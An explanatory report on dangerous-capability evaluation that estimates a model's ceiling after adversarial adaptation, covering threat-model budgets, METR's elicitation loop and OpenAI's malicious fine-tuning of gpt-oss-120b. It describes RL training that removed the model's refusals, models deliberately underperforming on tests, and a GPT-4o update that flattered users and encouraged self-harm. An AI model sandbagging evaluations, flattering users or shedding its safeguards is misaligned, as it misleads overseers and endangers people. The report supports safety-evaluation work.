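# Testing until performance saturates: estimating the most dangerous performance a model can reach after adaptation

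## What the test estimates, and why the score at release is not enough

Testing until performance saturates is a way of estimating how dangerous an AI model could become in other people's hands. Evaluators take a finished model and try to make it better at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. They train it further, give it tools or let it work for longer, until extra effort stops raising its score. They then judge the model's risk by this final score rather than its score at release. The method matters most for models that anyone can download, because whoever downloads one can do the same work unobserved.

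A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers set the weights by training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. Anyone who has the weights can use either technique to continue training the model from where the developer stopped.

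Whether outsiders hold a model's weights depends on how the model is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code. The main divide is between closed and open weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without holding its weights. Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model.

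People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* divides improvements made after pre-training into those that modify the weights and those that change how people use the model. One way to change how a model is used is to add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Another is to allow more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes). Below, adaptation means anything done to a finished model to raise its performance on a task, whether or not it changes the weights.

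Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's best performance on such a test.

### Three numbers that can pass for "the score"

Suppose an evaluator has one method of adaptation and can vary its budget. S(b) is the best score the method reaches with a budget of at most b.

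- The **score at release** is S(0), what the model scores as shipped.
- The **best observed score** is S(b) at the largest budget the evaluator tried.
- The **ceiling** is the level that S(b) approaches as b keeps growing.

An evaluator can always go back to an earlier version if further training makes the model worse, so S(b) never falls. Apart from measurement noise, the score at release is therefore no higher than the best observed score, which is no higher than the ceiling. The gaps between them can range from zero to nearly the whole scale.

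Most published results sit at the low end of this ordering. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Despite this generous budget, AISI said the setup probably underestimates the open models' maximum slightly, because its staff had not pursued elicitation specific to those models. Most developers of open models do less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

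### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If a model breaks into a test system even once, it has shown that it can, provided it had not memorised the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, since it shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has been as good as it could be.

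Barnett and Thiergart's main example involves no new training. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tests for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In its first published results, GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it). With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first score was therefore far below what the model could do without further training. This jump does not show that such gains are typical, and Barnett and Thiergart note that the same model improves more steadily on other benchmarks.

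The lower bound may not apply to real attacks. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% of further questions from the same set right, but real attacks may be harder than the test, or easier because they leave room for approaches the evaluators never tried.

A small mathematical model makes the direction of the error explicit. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and suppose that the model's true level is y<sub>t</sub>. Any test for a higher level fails automatically. Tests at or below the true level catch the capability only some of the time, at a rate r(u) for danger level u. The evaluators report ŷ, the highest level at which any test succeeded. The probability that this report is no higher than some level y is then

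P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y<sub>t</sub>.

The evaluators' report can never overstate the model's danger, so on average it understates it. If the detection rate is a constant k, the average shortfall is about 1/k. On a scale from 0 to 10 with k = 0.5, the evaluators underestimate the model's danger by about two points on average, and they have a probability of exp(−0.5), or 61%, of missing a model that is one point past a danger threshold. Weak elicitation acts like a low k. Assuming that danger lies on one scale is a strong simplification, but the downward bias does not depend on it.

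A decision to release a model depends on an upper bound on its dangerous performance, which testing does not supply. Calling a release acceptable means claiming that nobody in the threat model (the statement of who might misuse the model, with what skill, data, access and money) will raise the score above the danger line. That claim covers even attempts that no evaluator thought of. A high score can refute it, but a low score supports it only as far as the evaluators' effort matched the adversary's.

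Barnett and Thiergart write that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can elicit, not everything latent in the model. If evaluators are reliably better at elicitation than attackers, their failure to get a dangerous result is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators may have this advantage because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Publishing or leaking the weights removes most of the advantage, and that is also when the test is most needed.

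Saturation partly answers this. An evaluator who stops while the curve is still rising has to hope that no attacker will put in more effort. Once the curve has flattened, the amount of effort matters much less, because more of the same adds almost no performance. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. Strictly speaking, Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument, because the result is an estimate of a ceiling and an attacker with a different method can exceed it, but it is still a far better estimate than the score at release.

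### The adversary moves second

The case for judging a model by its saturated level is that the developer decides on release using the evidence available that day, before an adversary adapts the model. The adversary can then choose how much to spend and on what, and can use data and tools that did not exist when the developer tested. The developer cannot take published weights back, even if it learns that someone has succeeded. It therefore has to consider the best result an adversary could reach over the whole life of the model. Since it cannot know what budget the adversary will choose, the cautious course is to find the level at which a larger budget stops improving performance. Tse and colleagues similarly ask assessors of open models to track "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible".

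A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate risk when they don't test versions trained specially for a dangerous task. One reader correctly replied that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on release day. Evaluators therefore have to build it themselves.

The argument also depends on someone making the effort to adapt the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sophisticated group may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to put heavy resources into drawing skills out of a model that is no better than its own experts. They expect this to change once models exceed human ability or make attacks possible at a new scale. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest open models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated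 among well-resourced actors.

This argument applies almost unchanged to open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delist a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

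Weak adversaries also benefit from the work of strong ones. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user who can't fine-tune a large model can still download one that a professional team has altered. The relevant budget may therefore be that of the most capable group willing to publish its work.

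**Closed models with a fine-tuning service** let customers change the weights, but only by the methods the developer offers and on data it can inspect. In November 2025, OpenAI offered SFT for three GPT-4.1 models and RL for o4-mini, while Google offered SFT for several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). Tse and colleagues note that customers can still use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards. But the developer can close the service, even after an adversary has adapted the model. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not used its self-serve platform before. Existing customers may train until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A test for this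 kind of release should continue until performance saturates, using only the methods and data the service permits.

**Ordinary API access.** Without fine-tuning, an adversary can still write prompts, build scaffolds and pay for more test-time compute. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71% with these methods alone, so closed models also need testing with strong adaptation of this kind. There is less reason to plan around an unlimited budget, because the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and patch or withdraw the model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that advanced capabilities can spread even from closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Withdrawing the original model does not remove the models already trained on its outputs.

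**Stolen weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights can modify the model in all the ways that someone who downloads open weights can, and the stolen model is often more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. An evaluation that assumes outsiders cannot fine-tune the model therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. For a model worth stealing, it is prudent to run the open-weight test as well and report its result as the risk in case of theft.

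### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a developer plans to publish a model's weights and considers the model dangerous if it scores at least 50% on a set of hacking tasks. The unmodified model scores 12%. Evaluators fine-tune it with one fixed recipe and keep doubling the amount they spend.

| Adaptation budget | Best score so far | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | |
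| $1,000 | 15% | 3 points |
| $2,000 | 19% | 4 points |
| $4,000 | 26% | 7 points |
| $8,000 | 35% | 9 points |
| $16,000 | 45% | 10 points |
| $32,000 | 54% | 9 points |
| $64,000 | 60% | 6 points |
| $128,000 | 63% | 3 points |
| $256,000 | 64% | 1 point |

At release, the model scores 38 points below the threshold. An evaluator who stops after spending $4,000 can truthfully report that the score has more than doubled and is still 24 points short. But the gains are still growing at that point, so it is too early to stop. The score passes the 50% threshold between $16,000 and $32,000, then levels off towards a ceiling of about 65%.

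Whether 65% is the right number for the decision depends on the adversary. Someone with $5,000 and the same recipe would score a little under 30%, so for that person alone the ceiling greatly overstates the danger. But if the weights are open, that person could later reach a higher score. A richer group may publish its own fine-tuned version, or the work may get cheaper. If the price halves every year, in three years $4,000 will buy what $32,000 buys now, which is a score of 54%. The developer of a closed model could anticipate this and tighten access.

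A "maximum" is therefore always the maximum for a stated adversary, method, test and date. In the example, 64% is the highest score that a group with $256,000 reached with one recipe on one set of tasks in the month of the test. Some reviewers already check how companies account for the adversary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation as equal to that of potential attackers. It gave 75% to a company that tied its effort to the attackers' resources but did not specify what those resources were or how much compute went into fine-tuning. The date is easy to leave out, but it matters because a score can rise while the model's weights stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% when only the software that other people had written around it changed.

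## Setting the adversary's budget and running the adaptation loop

Before evaluators adapt a model, they have to write down which adversary they are imitating. A phrase like "a well-resourced group" is too vague to determine how long to train the model or how many attempts to allow. Many developers' policies are no more specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* covers twelve companies' published policies on severe AI risks. One of the more detailed descriptions, from the start-up Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Other companies write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either, and a few describe no adversary.

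### Turning a threat model into a budget

The taxonomy describes an adversary by skill with AI models, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time, with four or five levels for each. The money levels are based on the costs of past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Conti gang's ransomware campaigns fall in the $1 million to $10 million range.

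A 2024 report for the RAND Corporation by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues is a better guide for states. It sorts the groups that might steal a model's weights into five tiers. One of the lower tiers covers a single person who is good at information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. The top tier covers roughly 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

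The table draws on both sources. The criminal group is one of the taxonomy's sample profiles. The novice has the taxonomy's lowest levels of money and AI skill, but as much time as the lone researcher in its sample profiles.

| | Novice with a laptop | Small criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Up to $1 billion |
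| Time | One to six months | One day to one week | Years |
| Skill with AI models | Writes prompts | Builds tools and workflows around a model | Retrains models and invents new methods |
| Most GPU-hours the money buys | About 220 | About 220,000 | About 220 million |

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The last row assumes the adversary spends the whole budget on renting Nvidia H100 chips at $4.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the price in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

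A lack of computing power rarely stops the novice. *Token Buncher* (2025), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, reports that producing a harmful model from one that has had only pre-training takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as fine-tuning a finished model. Fine-tuning therefore takes a little under two GPU-hours, or less than $10 at the price above. The novice lacks the skill to fine-tune a model but can use open models that other people have fine-tuned, so a test that models this person should still include fine-tuning.

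The criminal group has money but very little time. To spend $1 million on chips within a week, it would have to rent about 1,300 of them at once. Its members can build software around a model but cannot retrain it, so a realistic test puts most of the budget into scaffolds and test-time compute. Evaluators cannot match a state's budget, so they can only extrapolate towards it or say that their result doesn't cover a state. OpenAI chose an adversary between the two for its test of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes an adversary with strong reinforcement-learning skills and a seven-figure compute budget.

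How much training data an adversary can get depends on the field as well as on money. Wei and colleagues point out that in hacking, an adversary usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. The adversary can therefore have the model attempt many tasks and use the successful attempts as training examples. In fields where only a laboratory experiment can show whether an answer is right, the adversary has to collect examples or pay experts to write them.

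Evaluators should also allow for what the adversary already knows. The taxonomy suggests giving the model hints on steps the adversary could manage alone. Otherwise the model may fail a task at a step where the adversary wouldn't have needed its help.

### What small budgets buy

Wei and colleagues gave an imagined attacker eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, and no help from human experts or stronger models. The attacker used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a contest for high-school students. With a standard scaffold, the model solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The best use of the eight hours raised this to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds (pass@k).

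Whether an attacker gets several attempts depends on the target. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack it as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the model beforehand on practice tasks. That takes more computing, since the attacker must first build the tasks and then train and test repeatedly. A threat model for hacking should therefore state whether the target allows retries.

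In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) set their budgets in dollars per attempt. They ran each of the 39 hacking-competition challenges in Cybench three times. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. They calculated the lower figure from the $2.10 runs by counting only the solutions that had cost $0.80 or less. This is fair because the model did not know its budget and so could not have planned around it. An evaluator can therefore run the test only at the largest budget and calculate the results for all the smaller ones.

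The whole DeepSeek run cost about $49. Both budgets are within the novice's means, so the results are lower bounds even for the weakest adversary in the table.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

Such a budget describes human adversaries, but a model can also be dangerous because of how it behaves on its own. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that human adversaries could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools for it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously an untrusted model might act when real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. Both use much the same techniques, and in both, evaluators test a stand-in for the real threat and then have to argue that the stand-in is at least as dangerous.

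A team of testers stands in for human adversaries. The result is an upper bound only if the team has at least as much skill and labour as the people it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model and is more skilled than most of them. The tasks must also resemble the real harm closely enough for the score to apply to it.

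The bound also assumes that conditions stay fixed. If someone publishes a better scaffold next year, it no longer holds. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can retest at intervals and respond if the score has risen. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the reasons to retest. For an open-weight model, retesting after release is too late. The developer would have needed to approximate, before release, everything that machine-learning researchers will invent while people still use the weights, and Redwood Research doubts that anyone can do this. The adversary's budget for an open release should therefore include a forecast of better methods.

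The assumptions about the model's own behaviour concern ways it might do worse in a test than in real use, including on purpose. If evaluators only write prompts for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to carry out any request, they are assuming that they have listed all the plausible ways the model could underperform, that the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely.

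If evaluators instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, they need three different assumptions. First, a model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks. Second, holding back must lower its score. This assumption fails if the graders can't tell good work from the best the model could do. Third, training must then remove the habit. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task and that task lands in the test half, training never penalizes the model for holding back.

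Testing until performance saturates is mainly human-bounding, but it also depends on overcoming the model's underperformance. A team that cannot do this will underestimate the maximum performance available to any adversary who can.

### The loop

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, described the basic procedure in guidelines from 2024. Evaluators first split their tasks into a development set, where they may try anything, and a held-out set, kept for the final score. If they adapted the model to the held-out tasks, it could learn those particular answers without getting better at the skill.

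*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from ten governments' testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in each set is what matters.

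AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist for the institute's own researchers, who are asked to choose an appropriate baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They must also prevent data leakage, for example by keeping held-out tasks and close copies of them out of the training material.

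A pilot can show that the evaluators' copy of the model is not working properly. If the copy scores well below the developer's published figure, the cause may be a wrong setting or a compressed version of the weights. Any later improvement from fixing such a fault would not be a gain from adaptation.

AISI's researchers also report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These reports are also useful in a saturation test, because a plateau is more believable if the evaluators can list a dozen methods they tried that didn't improve performance.

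The evaluators then run the model on the development set, read what it did and sort its failures by cause. METR distinguishes three classes:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small amount of training, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix removes them, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. Examples are a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an answer that the model submits unchecked although it has plenty of budget left.
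- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, say, or loses track of information from earlier in a long task.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget on long tasks. Telling it to check less would help there and cause mistakes on others.

METR treats a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. Such failures also recur in the same direction, such as when the model always underestimates how hard tasks are.

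The distinction can change a result completely. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing about 91% of its attempts. Neither figure measures hacking ability. The refusals are a real obstacle for someone with ordinary API access, so a test of that adversary should keep them. They are spurious if the adversary has stolen the weights, and evaluators should then remove them before measuring anything else.

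Evaluators repair the spurious failures and make a serious attempt at the real ones, by training the model or improving its scaffold. For a tradeoff, they either look for a reasonable fix on the development set or decide to patch it wherever it appears. Then they run the development set again and repeat the process. METR's stopping condition is that they have fixed or patched over all spurious failures and that one of the following is also true:

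- they have addressed all major types of failure; or
- they have addressed the top five causes of failure, but new types are emerging once they fix these.

They run the held-out set only after that. They count real failures on it as failures, but they may still correct for a spurious one by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by patching it and letting the model continue from that point, or by counting the run as a success.

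METR adds safeguards against evaluators who might want a low score. Excluding or repeating runs must not reduce the total, and an outside reviewer can read the records to check why each failed run counts as a failure. The evaluators also declare that they don't know an easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests this by trying to find one.

When METR published these guidelines, it described them as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The stopping condition is also a poor match for a saturation test, because it counts causes of failure rather than gains in score. A team could fix the five biggest causes, see new ones emerge and stop, even though each fix was still adding several points. The rule is reasonable for METR's purpose, which was to estimate what moderate effort would achieve without making all of that effort.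 Once a saturation test meets the condition, the recipe is good enough to be worth scaling up, and the evaluators should keep increasing the budget until the score stops rising.

When evaluators score the model at many budgets, they end up tuning on the held-out set if they use the held-out score after each step to choose their next change. They can avoid this by saving a copy of the model and its scaffold at every step, using only the development set to guide the work, and running all the copies on the held-out set at the end. They should also use development-set scores to select the best copy at each budget, because picking the highest held-out score would favour lucky runs.

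The full curve is worth this trouble. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

### A separate curve for each method

Wei and colleagues measured five ways of improving their hacking model and plotted the gain from each against its cost.

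| Method | What the attacker does | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the same task up to 10 times | Large gains that shrink with each attempt |
| Longer attempts | Raises the limit from 10 rounds of commands to 30 | Gains shrink as the model repeats itself or fills its memory |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its prompt after each failure | The best result for eight GPU-hours |
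| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on 33 of its own successful runs | Better on new puzzles, but less varied with longer training |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold | A better scaffold, but very uneven progress |

The curves level off for different reasons, so a plateau in one is weak evidence about the others. Repeated attempts stop helping when the model keeps trying the same ideas. Prompt refinement changes the ideas, and it solved more puzzles than the same number of repeated attempts. An evaluator who only repeated the original prompt might see the curve flatten and report a ceiling that an attacker could exceed by rewriting the prompt after each failure. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score saturates, and to publish evidence that it has.

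The gap between prompting and fine-tuning can matter even more. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data. The filtering worked as a safeguard, but not necessarily after fine-tuning. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model will still score low afterward.

Plateaus don't carry over reliably between kinds of task either. Kassianik and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash defensive tasks that involved investigating past attacks. Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, whereas raising it from $0.80 to $2.10 on the hacking challenges had added ten points. The two comparisons cover different ranges of spending, so they don't prove that hacking would have kept improving beyond $2.10, but they are a good reason not to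 assume that a plateau found on one test applies to another.

Adversaries can combine methods, so evaluators have to as well. Suppose that two methods each level off at 60% of tasks, and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Using both solves at least 60%. If the methods succeed on exactly the same tasks, the total stays at 60%, but if they overlap as little as possible, it reaches 100%. If success with one method is independent of success with the other, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Evaluators can't tell from the separate curves which case applies. A combination may also solve tasks that neither method solves alone. Longer attempts helped Wei and colleagues' model less than they might have because it kept repeating the same command, and fine-tuning that stopped the repetition could make the extra rounds useful.

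One method can also reduce the benefit of another. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on its successful runs for ten passes, it solved more of the development puzzles on the first attempt than before. But with many attempts, it solved fewer than the version they had trained for five passes. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. The first has a 50% chance of solving each of two tasks on every attempt. The second always solves one task and never solves the other. Both average 50% on a single attempt. After ten attempts, the first model, whose results vary, has almost certainly solved both tasks, while the second has still solved only one. An evaluator who picks the fine-tuned version with the best single-attempt score may therefore miss the version that would solve the most tasks for an adversary who can retry.

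Testing every combination is impractical. Five methods with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and each may require its own training run. A routine that needs fewer runs is to increase one method until it stops helping, keep the best version, move on to the next method, and repeat the cycle until a full round adds nothing. This gives a plateau for the combination, though it can miss two changes that help only together.

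## Fine-tuning for maximum harm: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 117 billion parameters. Before the release, five OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They called the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests.

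OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a danger level called High for each kind of risk it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a skilled adversary could push gpt-oss to that level. It left out AI self-improvement, which the framework also tracks, because the model was far from High in that category and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

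### The adversary and the two stages

The imagined adversary has strong RL skills, the infrastructure for RL, a seven-figure compute budget in dollars, and the ability to collect training data in the harmful field, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model's training run at 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9.5 million at $4.50 an hour. The top of a seven-figure budget would just cover that run, but not the failed experiments that come before one, so the adversary lacks expertise more than money. The researchers do not say how much compute they used, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the assumed budget the test covered.

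In the first stage, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, using a short extra round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% with only mild tuning of the training settings, and the model did as well as before on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In the second stage, the researchers trained gpt-oss for capability, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They used the RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. Few adversaries would have tools that good. The researchers still expected improvements in particular skills rather than a large general improvement, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL before release.

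### Biology: large gains where the model had been refusing

The biology training consisted mainly of practice with a web browser, which had helped earlier OpenAI models on the same kind of test, and training on public and internal biology datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

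They measured the result with four tests:

- **Gryphon Free Response** asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another model grades them against a detailed rubric.
- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn only at the bench or from colleagues.
- **ProtocolQA** has 108 short-answer questions about errors in published protocols.
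- **TroubleshootingBench** does the same with 52 protocols that PhD scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

A summary of the conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists the scores after each step, in percent:

| Test | Expert baseline | Original model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology data added | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
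| Free response | 20 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |

The expert baselines are of different kinds. On the tacit-knowledge test, the 80% baseline is the score for the answers that most experts chose. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which gpt-oss beat before any fine-tuning. The ProtocolQA baseline of 42% is the median expert's score. The 20% baseline for free response is approximate.

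The free-response score rose during the RL run from zero to more than three times the expert baseline. Nearly seven-eighths of that rise came from ending the refusals. The released model could already answer the questions and scored zero only because it refused to. Judging the danger by that score would have underestimated it by more than 60 points, and ending the refusals, the step that took the fewest resources, would have removed most of the error.

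On tacit knowledge, by contrast, removing refusals did not raise the score, browsing added about eight points, and the extra biology data added almost nothing. An evaluator who had only removed refusals would have missed the whole gain.

The ProtocolQA score barely changed, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for the skill it tests. The final score was 1.7 points above the original and 26 points below the expert baseline. With 108 questions, a score near 28% has a standard error of about four points, so even the dip after the first stage may be noise.

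SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, and the biology data did not help on these. The average score was 45.2% with refusals removed, 47.6% with browsing added and 46.7% after the biology data was added too. The data may have resembled OpenAI's own tests more than SecureBio's, although differences this small could also be chance. The score on the virology questions fell at each step, from 42.2% to 38.2% and then 36.4%. A worst-case estimate should therefore use the best score from any version on each test, not just the last version's scores.

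The researchers also tried spending more computation on each multiple-choice question by having several copies of the model answer it independently and taking the most popular answer. Adding more copies did not raise the score. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it can't help when most of the copies choose the same wrong answer.

Before pre-training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. If this weakened the model, an adversary might get an easy gain by training it on the missing data. To check, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, after giving both the same anti-refusal training. The two did about equally well on biology. This makes an easy gain less likely, but the test is indirect because OpenAI did not train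 gpt-oss on the missing data.

### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system or program to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels. They used about 40 others, from Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and a separate professional-level set for the final score. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools installed.

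It could also browse the web, where it could have cheated by finding published solutions to old challenges. The researchers had o3 list every site with a solution, then blocked those sites and any page containing the answer or the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating.

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model finished three percentage points below o3. The final test was a set of five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack in several steps. Every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers imply that the models had some success with hints, but the model card states that none solved a single scenario even then.

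They then tried other methods:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss by SFT on successful runs from a predecessor of o3. When that didn't help, they had gpt-oss reword the examples in its own style first, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. That did not help either.
- At each step of a task, they had the model propose several next actions and choose the best. This gave only minor gains.
- They gave the model repeated attempts and fitted a curve to estimate how many it would need.

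The researchers report that none of these methods added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

OpenAI attributes the smaller gain in hacking than in biology to what the training changed. Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and adding browsing. On the hacking tests, the original model never refused, and browsing helped little. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking skill. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints, or gave up early and guessed. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks, so a few hundred more hacking puzzles made little difference.

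Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares one of Meta's coding models with gpt-oss-120b on Cybench and describes several "soft refusals" by gpt-oss, in which the model gave general advice on how to solve a challenge instead of attempting it. A count of outright refusals would miss these. Soft refusals probably don't explain OpenAI's result, though, because OpenAI also tested a version with refusals removed, and training that rewards solved challenges should discourage a model from only giving advice.

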